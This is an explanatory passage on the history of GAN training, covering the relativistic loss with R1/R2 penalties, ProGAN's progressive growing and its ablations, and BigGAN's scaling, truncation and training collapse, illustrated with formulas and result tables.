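Pairing is meant to prevent mode collapse. Under the ordinary loss, one dividing line can be enough to separate all real images from all generated ones, and the generator can satisfy the loss by moving all its images just across that line at the same place. When the discriminator judges each generated image against a real one, it has to maintain a dividing line near every real image, so bunching images together no longer helps the generator. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the relativistic loss has no points where the generator gets stuck with part of the variety missing.

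Training may never reach the solution even when a path to it exists. In the small GAN, the real point 0 always scores 0, so the relativistic loss differs from the ordinary one only by a constant, and the two networks circle the solution as before. Huang and colleagues proved that the unrestrained relativistic loss can fail to converge when the data lie close to a single point, and that convergence near the solution is restored by adding either R1 or R2, which applies the same penalty at generated images. Their proof follows Mescheder and colleagues, generalises the eigenvalue calculation above, and needs similar assumptions, including a start close to the solution. There, any small error in the two networks is a mixture of patterns that each grow or decay at their own rate, and the penalty makes all of them decay.

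That last assumption is a serious limitation, since a new generator starts out far from meeting it. Huang and colleagues tested how far practice departs from the proof, using the same kind of three-digit images that Metz and colleagues had used to measure lost variety. With R1 alone, training broke down early under both losses, and changing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. R1 restrains the discriminator only at real images. Early in training, the generated images lie far from the real ones, and there the discriminator's slope grew without limit. With both R1 and R2, training was stable. Training with the ordinary loss then yielded 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations, and training with the relativistic loss yielded all of them.

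This was a small network without the usual normalisation layers, and Nvidia's StyleGAN generators had trained successfully with R1 alone, so R2 is not always necessary. The loss also improved image quality only modestly. On faces 256 pixels wide, it lowered the FID of a stripped-down generator from 12.46 to 11.65. Newer network designs, which Huang and colleagues said the stable loss made possible, lowered it to 7.05.

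## ProGAN, 2017, and the step to 1,024-pixel faces

In the autumn of 2017 most GANs still made small images, and almost all the public datasets used to train them had images at most 480 pixels wide. That October, *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) described a system that made faces 1,024 pixels wide. All four researchers worked at Nvidia, and their system became known as ProGAN. Another GAN had already made images of a million pixels, but the Nvidia researchers judged their own far more varied and convincing. ProGAN used an existing loss, WGAN-GP. Its main novelty was that both networks started small and gained layers during training.

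### Why resolution made training harder

A colour image 1,024 pixels on each side consists of 3,145,728 numbers, 256 times as many as one of DCGAN's 64-pixel images. Karras and colleagues gave two reasons why higher resolution hurts training.

One difficulty with generating larger images is that fakes become easier to spot. At 4 × 4 pixels, a generated face needs only a few plausible patches of colour, but at 1,024 pixels any regular flaw in the hair or skin shows that it is fake. The discriminator then separates real from generated images almost perfectly, which leaves the generator with little useful gradient.

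As evidence, Karras and colleagues cited *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016), which had measured something slightly different. Odena and colleagues generated ImageNet pictures at 128 × 128, shrank some of them, and counted how often a classifier recognised the intended class. It recognised 5.0% of the generated images at 32 pixels and 10.1% at 128, compared with 24% and 81% of real photographs. The gap between real and generated images therefore grew from 19 percentage points to 71. This evidence is indirect, because nobody trained a discriminator at each size to tell real from fake, but it supports the claim, since the extra pixels carried a lot of information that the generator failed to reproduce.

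The other reason is memory. During a training step, the processor stores the layers' outputs for every image in the batch, and each doubling of the image width quadruples the size of those outputs at the top resolution. The batch has to shrink to make room, and ProGAN's fell from 16 images at low resolutions to 3 at 1,024 pixels. A gradient averaged over three images is noisy, and batch normalisation, which DCGAN had relied on, would have to estimate a mean and a spread from the same three.

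### Growing the networks

Progressive growing postpones both problems. The procedure is:

1. Start with a generator and a discriminator that handle only 4 × 4 images. Train them until the discriminator has processed 800,000 real photographs, all shrunk to 4 × 4.
2. Add a block of layers to each network for images twice as wide. Over the next 800,000 photographs, raise the weight of the new block steadily from 0 to 1.
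3. Train for another 800,000 photographs with the new block at full weight, so that the networks stabilise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images are 1,024 pixels wide.

Eight doublings lead from 4 to 1,024, which gives this timetable:

| Image width | New block starts to fade in after | Block at full weight after | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | start | 16 |
| 8 | 0.8 million images | 1.6 million | 16 |
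| 16 | 2.4 million | 3.2 million | 16 |
| 32 | 4.0 million | 4.8 million | 16 |
| 64 | 5.6 million | 6.4 million | 16 |
| 128 | 7.2 million | 8.0 million | 16 |
| 256 | 8.8 million | 9.6 million | 14 |
| 512 | 10.4 million | 11.2 million | 6 |
| 1,024 | 12.0 million | 12.8 million | 3 |

The fade in step 2 protects the layers that have already learned something. A new block starts with random weights, and switching it on at once would replace a decent small image with noise. During the step from 16 to 32 pixels, the generator instead outputs a blend:

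$$x = (1-\alpha)\,\text{up}(x_{16}) + \alpha\, x_{32}$$

Here x₁₆ is the image from the old layers, "up" doubles its width by repeating each pixel, x₃₂ is the image from the new block, and α is the weight. After 400,000 images, α is 0.5 and the old layers' image and the new block's image contribute equally. The discriminator likewise passes the image through its own new block with weight α and passes a half-size copy straight to the older layers with weight 1 − α. Real photographs get the same blend of two resolutions, because otherwise the discriminator could identify them by their sharpness alone. The older layers keep training throughout.

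Karras and colleagues argued that growing the networks replaces one hard problem with a series of easier ones. Small images come in fewer distinct kinds, so early training is stable. By the time training reaches fine detail, the layers that set the overall layout have nearly settled, and the new layers only have to refine it. *MSG-GAN* (Karnewar and Wang, 2019) connected this to the overlap problem that Arjovsky and Bottou had analysed. Real and generated images are easier to match at low resolution, where there are fewer dimensions. Once they match there, training at the next resolution starts with two sets of images that already overlap substantially.

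Earlier systems had also built images in stages, but they typically trained a separate generator and discriminator for each size. ProGAN has one of each, both with about 23 million parameters. About nine-tenths of the generator's parameters are in the blocks for 32 pixels and below, and the last block, for 1,024 pixels, has only about 7,000. Growing the network during training therefore postpones much of the computation but little of the network's capacity.

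### Three changes inside the networks

ProGAN also has three smaller parts, none of which adds any parameters to train.

**Minibatch standard deviation** targets mode collapse by giving the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ. Salimans and colleagues had already tried this with minibatch discrimination, in which a large learned layer compares the images. ProGAN reduces the comparison to one number:

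$$s = \frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{c,h,w}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(a_{n,c,h,w}-\bar{a}_{c,h,w}\right)^2}$$

In this formula, a is the value of feature c at position (h, w) for the nth of N images, and ā is its average over the batch. C, H and W are the number of features and the height and width of the grid. The square root is the standard deviation of one feature at one position. Near the end of the discriminator there are 512 features on a 4 × 4 grid, so s is the average of 8,192 standard deviations, and the discriminator receives it as a 513th feature. If the generator makes the same face every time, s is 0. A batch of real photographs gives a larger value, so the discriminator can reject the repeated faces, and its gradient trains the generator to make more varied ones.

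**Equalised learning rate** prevents some layers from learning much faster than others. Engineers usually start a layer's weights at random values whose typical size depends on how many inputs each unit has. The Adam optimiser then changes every weight by roughly the same amount per step, whatever the weight's size, so small weights change proportionally faster. ProGAN starts all weights at a typical size of 1 and rescales them whenever the network runs:

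$$\hat{w} = \frac{w}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{n/2}$$

where n is the number of inputs to each unit. A 3 × 3 convolution over 512 features has n = 4,608 and c = 48, while one over 16 features has n = 144 and c ≈ 8.5. Under the usual method their weights would start at typical sizes of 1/48 ≈ 0.021 and 1/8.5 ≈ 0.118. With ProGAN's learning rate of 0.001, a step would change the first by about 4.8% and the second by about 0.85%, so a rate that suited one layer would be wrong for the other. With the rescaling, a step changes both by about 0.1%.

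**Pixelwise normalisation** stops a runaway escalation between the two networks. Karras and colleagues saw mode collapse happen within about a dozen batches. It commonly began when the discriminator overshot and produced exaggerated gradients, after which the values inside both networks grew and grew. After each 3 × 3 convolution in the generator, ProGAN therefore rescales the N feature values at every pixel so that their average square is 1:

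$$b_{x,y} = \frac{a_{x,y}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a^{j}_{x,y}\right)^2 + 10^{-8}}}$$

The values (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become about (0.85, 1.13), because the normalization keeps the proportions between values but removes their overall size. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Karras and colleagues were surprised that such a blunt constraint did no apparent harm. It changed the results little on most datasets, but it stopped values from escalating when they began to.

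Equalised learning rate has outlasted ProGAN. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a similar rescaling in diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in many small steps. R3GAN, the simplified GAN of 2025, uses neither equalised learning rate nor minibatch standard deviation. To train without them, Huang and colleagues had to cut the learning rate fifty-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.00005.

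### CelebA-HQ

No existing collection had enough large, sharp and varied faces, so Karras and colleagues made one. They started from CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs from the web, which ranged from 43 × 55 pixels to 6,732 × 8,984. Some showed crowds and others only part of a face. The researchers processed every photograph as follows:

1. One neural network removed the artefacts of JPEG compression, and another enlarged the picture four times.
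2. Where the face ran past the edge of the picture, they extended it with a mirrored and blurred border.
3. They used the marked positions of the eyes and mouth to choose a tilted square around the face. Its side was four times the distance between the eyes, or 3.6 times the distance from eyes to mouth if that was larger.
4. They scaled the square to 1,024 × 1,024.

When the first rule in step 3 determines the size, everyone's eyes end up exactly 256 pixels apart. This alignment makes faces much easier for a GAN to generate than ImageNet images.

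The researchers then ranked the results by a measure that favours sharp images with detail at many scales, kept the best 30,000 and discarded the other 85%. They named the set CelebA-HQ, and it became a standard test for face generators. The enlarging network, which was itself trained against a discriminator, created some of the fine detail in the set's "real" faces. A generator that scores well on CelebA-HQ has therefore learned to match these processed pictures, which differ somewhat from camera originals.

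### Results and cost

ProGAN reached an FID of 7.30 on CelebA-HQ at full size. Karras and colleagues printed the nearest training photographs beside some generated faces so readers could check for copying. They also trained a separate network on each of 30 scene and object categories at 256 × 256, using the same settings, and found that some categories worked better than others.

They reported an Inception Score of 8.80 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs. The best earlier score was 7.90 without class labels and 8.87 with them. Karnewar and Wang give 11.34 for the real photographs. The 8.80 came from the best of ten runs. The average was 8.56, which Karras and colleagues considered more meaningful and which was still well above 7.90. Part of the gain may have come from raising the target slope for WGAN-GP's discriminator from 1 to 750, which they did only for this dataset. Steeper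 slopes let the discriminator separate the ten classes more abruptly, which reduced "ghosts", images that fall between two classes.

The final face network took four days to train on eight of Nvidia's V100 processors, or 32 processor-days. An earlier version took 20 days on a single P100, an older chip, according to Nvidia's *Generating Photorealistic Images of Fake Celebrities with Artificial Intelligence*. When Karras and colleagues released their code in 2018, they estimated a month on one V100 for the original configuration and two days on eight for an optimised one. These figures cover one successful run and leave out the experiments that led to it. Even so, a university group with a single good processor could have repeated the result within weeks.

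Growing made much of this practical. In a speed test on one P100, the version that grew to 1,024 pixels processed 6.4 million images in 96 hours. Extrapolating from a shorter run, Karras and colleagues estimated that a full-size network would need about 520 hours for the same number, 5.4 times as long. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of growing, because it counts a 4 × 4 image the same as a 1,024 × 1,024 one. Once both versions work at full size, they process images equally fast. Growing reached comparable image quality about twice as fast at 128 pixels, and up to six times as fast at higher resolutions.

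### The sliced Wasserstein distance

To find out which parts of ProGAN mattered, Karras and colleagues wanted a score that covered both quality and variety. Odena and colleagues had measured variety with MS-SSIM, a score from image compression research that rates how similar two images look on a scale from 0 to 1. A low average over many pairs of generated images indicates variety. But the calculation doesn't include real images, so a generator can get a good score with varied images of poor quality.

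The replacement is the sliced Wasserstein distance (SWD), which compares small patches of real and generated images. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Take 16,384 images from each collection and split each one into levels. The lowest level is the image shrunk to 16 × 16, and each level above it, at twice the width, holds the detail that shrinking removed.
2. From each level of each image, cut 128 patches of 7 × 7 pixels. That gives about 2.1 million patches per level, each a list of 147 numbers. Adjust the colours of each collection to a standard mean and spread.
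3. Choose a random direction in the 147-dimensional space and project every patch onto it, so that one number represents each patch. Sort the real numbers and the generated numbers, and average the gaps between those of equal rank.
4. Repeat for 512 directions and average the results.

In symbols,

$$\text{SWD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|u^{(k)}_i - v^{(k)}_i\right|$$

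where u and v are the sorted real and generated numbers for direction k, K is 512 and M is the number of patches. Sorting is what makes the method cheap. The earth mover distance is very hard to compute in 147 dimensions, but along a line the least work always comes from matching the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. If the real numbers are 1, 2 and 4 and the generated ones are 6, 2 and 2, the sorted gaps are 1, 0 and 2, and the distance is 1.

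Each level gets its own score, and lower is better. The 16-pixel level reflects the overall layout, and the finest level reflects edges and noise. The scores don't take into account where in the picture each patch came from, so a well-drawn eye in the wrong place adds little to the scores at the fine levels. A patch at the 16-pixel level covers about a fifth of the picture, so a misplaced eye is more likely to raise the score at that level.

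### The ablation at 128 × 128

The ablation began with the WGAN-GP set-up of Gulrajani and colleagues and added one part of ProGAN at a time, each on top of the last. Karras and colleagues ran it on CelebA faces and on bedrooms, both at 128 × 128. They deliberately used a weaker network and stopped after 10 million real images, to make the differences easier to see. The distances below are multiplied by 1,000:

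| Configuration | Faces: 128 level | 64 level | 32 level | 16 level | Faces: average | Faces: MS-SSIM | Bedrooms: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, batch of 64 | 12.99 | 7.79 | 7.62 | 8.73 | 9.28 | 0.2854 | 11.25 |
| + progressive growing | 4.62 | 2.64 | 3.78 | 6.06 | 4.28 | 0.2838 | 7.60 |
| + batch of 16 | 75.42 | 41.33 | 41.62 | 26.57 | 46.23 | 0.4065 | 49.52 |
| + revised training settings | 9.20 | 6.53 | 4.71 | 11.84 | 8.07 | 0.3027 | 6.54 |
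| + minibatch discrimination (then removed) | 10.76 | 6.28 | 6.04 | 16.29 | 9.84 | 0.3057 | 8.43 |
| + minibatch standard deviation | 13.94 | 5.67 | 2.82 | 5.71 | 7.04 | 0.2950 | 6.48 |
| + equalised learning rate | 4.42 | 3.28 | 2.32 | 7.52 | 4.39 | 0.2902 | 4.02 |
| + pixelwise normalisation | 4.06 | 3.04 | 2.02 | 5.13 | 3.56 | 0.2845 | 4.01 |
| Full network, longer training | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.24 | 4.99 | 2.96 | 0.2828 | 3.31 |

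Progressive growing cut the average distance on faces by more than half, from 9.28 to 4.28, and on bedrooms by about a third. The improvement was largest in fine detail, with the distance falling by about 65% at the 128- and 64-pixel levels and by 31% at the 16-pixel level.

Shrinking the batch from 64 to 16 then made the score nearly eleven times worse, at 46.23. Growing alone clearly didn't protect against small batches, which 1,024-pixel images would require. The largest recovery, to 8.07, came when Karras and colleagues removed batch normalisation and layer normalisation (a similar method that works on one image at a time) and adjusted several other settings. Because they made all these changes together, the table doesn't show which one caused the improvement.

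Equalised learning rate had the best results of the three new parts, with a reduction of 38% on both datasets. Pixelwise normalisation helped on faces and made no difference on bedrooms. Minibatch standard deviation beat the older minibatch discrimination, but its contribution was small and uneven. It improved the layout of the faces, worsened their finest detail, and left the bedrooms almost unchanged. A separate test on the three-digit images of Metz and colleagues was no more decisive, because adding minibatch standard deviation raised the number of digit combinations from 857 to 881 out of 1,000, while results varied by around 40 or 50 between runs.

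On faces, a batch of 16 beat the score that growing had achieved with a batch of 64 only after all of these changes were made. On bedrooms, the revised training settings alone were enough, scoring 6.54 against 7.60. The final 2.96 on faces came from restoring the network to full capacity and training it for longer, without adding any new part. MS-SSIM barely changed between the first row and the last, although the images had improved greatly.

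### How much growing contributed

Only the first two rows of the table isolate the effect of growing. They share a loss, a batch size and a network, and the large difference between them is good evidence that growing helped WGAN-GP at 128 pixels within a budget of 10 million images. Stopping early favours methods that learn quickly, so the gap could partly reflect faster learning rather than a better final result. Karras and colleagues plotted the distances over time, however, and reported that the growing version "converges to a considerably better optimum", which counts against that explanation. The table gives one figure per configuration and no measure of variation between runs.

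A more serious gap is that the table doesn't show how the complete system would do without growing, since every configuration after the first includes it. The revised settings and the equalised learning rate also stabilise training, so they might have made growing partly redundant. The ablation also didn't cover 1,024 pixels, where the case for growing is strongest.

In 2018, Mescheder and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA-HQ at 1,024 pixels with all its layers present from the start. They used the R1 penalty and none of ProGAN's stabilising techniques, and training converged on four ordinary graphics cards. Training at that size therefore didn't require growing the network. They published samples but no score, so their result doesn't show whether growing improved the images.

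Karnewar and Wang came closest to supplying the missing row. On 70,000 faces at 1,024 pixels, a network that was essentially ProGAN without growing reached an FID of 14.20, while ProGAN itself, trained with Nvidia's code, reached 9.49. That 4.7-point gap is well above the 1.5-point difference between their ProGAN score and the one Nvidia had published. The two networks also differed in some training settings, so growing may not account for the whole gap.

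Their alternative trains every layer from the start and links the generator's intermediate images directly to the matching layers of the discriminator. It reached 8.36 without growing. On 8,000 photographs of flowers, where nobody had tuned the growing schedule, it reached 28.27 against ProGAN's 60.40. Growing requires engineers to choose a training length, a fade length and sometimes a learning rate for each resolution, and choices that suit celebrity faces may not suit flowers. The benefit of growing seems to have come from giving the generator useful gradients at every scale, and growing was one of several ways to do that. Nvidia's own researchers dropped growing two years later, in StyleGAN2.

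## BigGAN, 2018, and the effect of scale

ProGAN produced its best images when trained on aligned faces. On ImageNet, the best GANs of early 2018 still often failed to generate a whole animal. That autumn, Brock and colleagues presented BigGAN, which raised the best Inception Score at 128 × 128 pixels from 52.5 to 166, about the score of real photographs. They did this mainly by training an existing design with wider layers and much larger batches, but part of the gain came from changing how they sampled latent codes after training.

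### SN-GAN, SAGAN and class labels

The first of BigGAN's two direct predecessors was SN-GAN, a GAN with spectral normalisation. Miyato and colleagues trained it on all of ImageNet, where versions without normalisation collapsed at the start of training. They believed it was the first GAN to make decent images across the whole dataset with a single pair of networks. Odena and colleagues had earlier trained a separate pair for every ten classes.

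The score usually quoted for SN-GAN, an IS of 36.8, comes from a companion paper, *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (Miyato and Koyama, 2018), which changed how the networks use the class label. The generator receives the label through its batch normalisation layers. Each layer normalises its features, then multiplies them by a gain and adds a bias, both learned separately for each class. The same latent code can therefore produce a terrier or a mushroom, depending on the label.

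The discriminator needs the label too, or the generator could ignore it without penalty. Miyato and Koyama's discriminator computes

$$D(x, y) = v_y \cdot \phi(x) + \psi(\phi(x))$$

Here φ(x) is a list of features of the image, v_y is a learned list of the same length for class y, and ψ is a score that does not depend on the label. Suppose the features measure fur and wheels, and an image has the values (3, 0). If the dog vector is (1, −1) and the truck vector is (−1, 1), labeling the image a dog adds 3 to its score and labeling it a truck subtracts 3.

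This design had an IS of 29.7 after 450,000 generator steps and 36.8 after 850,000. A discriminator that appended the label to the image features had an IS of 21.1 after 450,000 steps. Miyato and Koyama also trained the design of Odena and colleagues, which adds a classifier, on all 1,000 classes. Its IS peaked at 28.5, but by the end of training it could make only one image for most classes.

The second predecessor, SAGAN, addressed the missing body parts. A convolutional layer combines values from a small neighbourhood, so information about a dog's head has to pass through several layers before it can affect the feet. Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*, suggested this as a reason why GANs drew dogs with realistic fur but no clearly separate feet. They added a self-attention layer to both networks, which connects every position in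 the grid of features directly to every other:

$$\beta_{j,i} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_i \exp(s_{ij})}, \qquad y_j = x_j + \gamma \sum_i \beta_{j,i}\, h(x_i)$$

For each position j, the layer computes a score s_ij for the relevance of every position i and turns the scores into weights β that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The layer then uses these weights to average the transformed features h(x_i), multiplies the result by a learned number γ, and adds it to the existing features x_j. Because γ starts at 0, the network relies on local features at first and brings in distant positions gradually.

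Zhang and colleagues' network had an IS of 42.9 and an FID of 22.96 without attention. Adding attention on a 64 × 64 grid improved these to 52.5 and 18.65. An ordinary convolutional block with as many parameters in the same place made both scores worse, at 39.0 and 28.82, so the improvement from attention didn't come from added size. The improvement was largest for classes with a definite shape, such as goldfish and Saint Bernards. Zhang and colleagues also applied spectral normalisation to both the generator and the discriminator, and gave the discriminator a learning rate four times the generator's. With these settings, they saw no significant loss of quality in a million training steps. Each model took about two weeks to train on four graphics processors.

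### Larger batches and wider layers

Brock and colleagues took SAGAN's design as their baseline and changed it in stages. The scores below are for 128 × 128 images without truncation. Runs listed at 1,000,000 steps stayed stable throughout. For the other runs, the number given is the step at which training collapsed.

| Configuration | Batch size | Features in the narrowest layers | Parameters (millions) | Steps | FID | IS |
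|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | 256 | 64 | 81.5 | 1,000,000 | 18.65 | 52.5 |
| Larger batch | 512 | 64 | 81.5 | 1,000,000 | 15.30 | 58.8 |
| Larger batch | 1,024 | 64 | 81.5 | 1,000,000 | 14.88 | 63.0 |
| Larger batch | 2,048 | 64 | 81.5 | 732,000 | 12.39 | 76.9 |
| + wider layers | 2,048 | 96 | 173.5 | 295,000 | 9.54 | 93.0 |
| + shared class embeddings | 2,048 | 96 | 160.6 | 185,000 | 9.18 | 94.9 |
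| + latent code fed to many layers | 2,048 | 96 | 158.3 | 152,000 | 8.73 | 98.8 |
| + orthogonal regularisation | 2,048 | 96 | 158.3 | 165,000 | 8.51 | 99.3 |
| All changes, original width | 2,048 | 64 | 71.3 | 371,000 | 10.48 | 86.9 |

Making the batch eight times larger raised the IS by 46%. Brock and colleagues conjectured that a larger batch covers more of the variety in the data and so gives both networks better gradients. A batch of 256 images can include at most about a quarter of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while a batch of 2,048 averages about two images per class.

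The 46% somewhat overstates the effect of batch size because the first row is SAGAN's published score, and Brock and colleagues used different settings in their own runs, including lower learning rates and two discriminator steps for every generator step. The gain between their own runs at batch sizes of 512 and 2,048 was 31%. The larger batches also required more computation. The generator trained on about 1.5 billion of its own images in 732,000 steps at a batch size of 2,048, compared with 256 million in SAGAN's million steps.

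Other engineers have since reproduced a large difference between batch sizes. *StudioGAN* (2022) describes a software library that reimplements more than 30 GANs. Its version of BigGAN had an IS of 44.0 with batches of 256 and 97.8 with batches of 2,048, almost exactly the published figure. Its version of SAGAN reached only 19.2, far below the published 52.5, and the library's developers could not identify the cause. SAGAN's published score was probably not a fluke, since Brock and colleagues got 58.8 from the same basic design with batches of 512.

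Widening every layer by 50% roughly doubled the number of parameters and raised the IS by another 21%. Doubling the depth made the results worse at first. Brock and colleagues later made depth useful by using a different type of block in a model called BigGAN-deep. It has about 85 million parameters, not many more than SAGAN and far fewer than the original BigGAN, yet it scored better than both. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't explain the progress.

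The next two changes mostly made training more efficient. Separate gains and biases for 1,000 classes in every layer take up many parameters, so BigGAN uses shared embeddings: each class has one learned list of numbers, from which every layer computes its own gains and biases. This made training 37% faster. BigGAN also splits its latent code of 120 numbers into six parts and feeds them to different depths of the generator, so the code can directly influence both layout and detail. Each of the last three additions raised the IS by less than 4 points, while repeated runs varied by about 1 to 4 points, so their separate effects on quality are uncertain.

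Brock and colleagues trained the models on 128 to 512 cores of Google's TPU v3, a machine-learning processor, and most took one to two days. They did not need progressive growing, even at 512 × 512 pixels.

### Truncation and orthogonal regularisation

During training, every number in BigGAN's latent code comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Truncation, applied only when the trained generator makes images, redraws any number whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold until the new number falls within it. A lower threshold gives cleaner, more typical images with less variety, and users can adjust it without retraining the model.

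Truncation gives the generator codes unlike any it was trained on, even though individual numbers near zero were the most common in training. A code of 120 untruncated numbers has a length of about √120 ≈ 11 and is almost never shorter than 8. With a threshold of 0.5, the typical length drops to about 3. Truncation works only if the generator behaves smoothly on these unfamiliar codes, and many of the larger models didn't. They produced saturation artefacts instead of better pictures.

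Orthogonal regularisation was the remedy. In its usual form, it adds this cost for each weight matrix W:

$$R = \beta\,\lVert W^{\top} W - I \rVert^2$$

The columns of W act as filters, each responding to one pattern in the layer's input. WᵀW lists how much every pair of filters overlaps, and the identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cost therefore pushes filters to have length 1 and not to overlap. Brock and colleagues found this too restrictive and dropped the demand on length:

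$$R = \beta\,\lVert W^{\top} W \odot (\mathbf{1} - I) \rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which here removes the diagonal. The filters (2, 0) and (0, 3) don't overlap, so the relaxed form gives no penalty, while the usual form gives β × ((4 − 1)² + (9 − 1)²) = 73β. The filters (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6, which appears twice in the matrix, and both forms give a penalty of β × 2 × 0.6² = 0.72β.

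Only 16% of the models tolerated truncation without the penalty, compared with 60% with it. The penalty hardly changed the scores of untruncated samples, so it was useful almost entirely because it made truncation possible. The explanation for why it works is informal. Filters that overlap less should make a layer respond more evenly to different directions in its input, so that more of the latent space leads to good images. StyleGAN, which came out a few months later, applies truncation at a different point in the generator.

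### The jump from 52.5 to 166.5

With truncation, one trained generator can have many different scores. These are the results at 128 × 128 pixels:

| Model | No truncation: FID | No truncation: IS | IS matched to real images: FID | IS matched to real images: IS | Highest IS: FID | Highest IS: IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN-GAN | 27.62 | 36.8 | – | – | – | – |
| SAGAN | 18.65 | 52.5 | – | – | – | – |
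| BigGAN | 8.7 | 98.8 | 9.6 | 166.3 | 25 | 206 |
| BigGAN-deep | 5.7 | 124.5 | 7.4 | 166.5 | 25 | 253 |

The headline figures come from the middle pair of columns. Brock and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the IS matched that of real ImageNet photographs held back from training, about 166, and then reported the FID at that setting. They considered this a reasonable way to keep the most variety while still making recognisable objects. They therefore chose the IS in advance and measured only the FID. When they added BigGAN-deep to the paper, the headline FID improved from 9.6 to 7.4, while the IS moved only from 166.3 to 166.5.

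SAGAN's IS of 52.5 was measured without truncation, so the fair comparison is with the untruncated scores of 98.8 for BigGAN and 124.5 for BigGAN-deep. These are 1.9 and 2.4 times SAGAN's score, while the headline IS is 3.2 times as high. The headline FID understates the improvement, because the truncation that raised the IS also reduced variety. Without truncation, BigGAN-deep's FID was 5.7, less than a third of SAGAN's. On either measure, this was an unusually large gain for a few months' work.

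The larger figure spread more widely. Synced's *BigGAN* (2018) quoted a tweet by the DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals saying that BigGAN raised Inception Scores by more than 100. In the version of the paper then available, the rise without truncation was 46.

The last two columns show that the IS is an unreliable measure of realism. With strong truncation, both generators had a much higher IS than real photographs but a worse FID than SAGAN.

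### Missing variety and difficult classes

Synced also reported a question from the software developer Tianqi Chen, who wanted to know how much of the distribution BigGAN had captured. Vinyals helped to answer it the following year. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced all of ImageNet's training photographs with images from BigGAN-deep, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on real photographs. If the generator had captured each class fully, the classifier should have done about as well as one trained on the originals. They repeated the test at several truncation settings, with images 256 pixels wide:

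| Training images | Truncation setting (lower is stricter) | IS | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 0.2 | 339 | 20.75 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.5 | 316 | 14.37 | 15.7% |
| BigGAN-deep | 1.0 | 215 | 7.42 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 1.5 | 109 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep | 2.0 | 50 | 28.67 | 41.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 332 | 2.47 | 73.1% |

The setting with the highest IS gave the worst classifier, which correctly classified only one photograph in twenty. Even with the best setting, accuracy was 30 percentage points lower than for the classifier trained on real images. A lack of variety is the most natural explanation for the worst results, although a classifier might also pick up flaws in generated images that people don't notice. VQ-VAE-2, a generator that isn't a GAN, had a far worse FID of 38.05 but gave 54.8% accuracy. BigGAN-deep's excellent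 FID therefore didn't mean it had nearly matched the real distribution.

Accuracy also varied widely between classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real photographs of hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. For a few other classes, including red foxes and strawberries, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on real photographs.

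Brock and colleagues saw a similar unevenness when they looked at the images. Dogs came out well, while crowds and human faces came out badly. Crowds are rarer in ImageNet and depend more on large-scale structure than on texture, and people are especially sensitive to errors in faces. Attention had made it easier to coordinate distant parts of an image but hadn't solved the problem. Some images also mixed features of different classes, which Brock and colleagues called class leakage.

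### Why the large models collapsed

Every configuration with a batch size of 2,048 eventually collapsed during training, and the wider ones collapsed sooner. To find out why, Brock and colleagues tracked the singular values of each weight matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. The largest is called the spectral norm. In most of the generator's layers these values were well behaved, but in some, typically the first, the spectral norm grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse.

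The growth in the largest singular value of the generator's weights could have been a cause of collapse or only a symptom. To find out, the researchers penalised that value or capped it directly. This stopped it from exploding, but training still collapsed, so controlling the generator's weights was not enough to prevent collapse.

Restraining the discriminator did prevent collapse, but it greatly reduced the IS. The R1 penalty cut the IS by 45% at its recommended strength of 10, and by 20% at a strength of 1, the lowest that still prevented collapse. Other ways of restraining the discriminator also lowered the IS. Brock and colleagues found it better to let the collapse happen late in training and keep a copy of the generator from before it. This is why the best models in the table above have the shortest runs.

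The BigGAN researchers also froze one network shortly before the expected collapse and continued to train the other. The discriminator remained stable when the generator was frozen, but the generator collapsed at once when the discriminator was frozen. They concluded that stability depends on how the two networks interact rather than on either one alone.

Brock and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator was memorising its training photographs. It classified more than 98% of them correctly, but only 50–55% of real photographs it had not been trained on, about the same as guessing. They took this as confirmation that it was memorising, but didn't consider it a fault, because the discriminator's purpose is to give the generator a useful signal, which doesn't require it to classify new photographs correctly.

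The figure of 50–55% is puzzling because a discriminator that accepted only memorised photographs would reject nearly all the new ones and score close to 0%, while one that had learned what real photographs look like would score close to 100%. In *GAN discriminators don't generalize*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that the network's output is arbitrary on images unlike those in its training. Nobody in the discussion had a tested explanation, and it remains unclear how training against a discriminator that can't recognise new photographs enables a generator to make them.

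### JFT-300M

Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection. They used 292 million images with the 8,500 most common labels, more than 200 times as many images as ImageNet has. Training remained stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps without any new stabilising technique. Doubling the network's width from 64 to 128 lowered the FID from 23.5 to 13.8, whereas that much width had brought no benefit on ImageNet. These FIDs were calculated with a classifier trained on JFT-300M, so they aren't comparable with the ImageNet scores.

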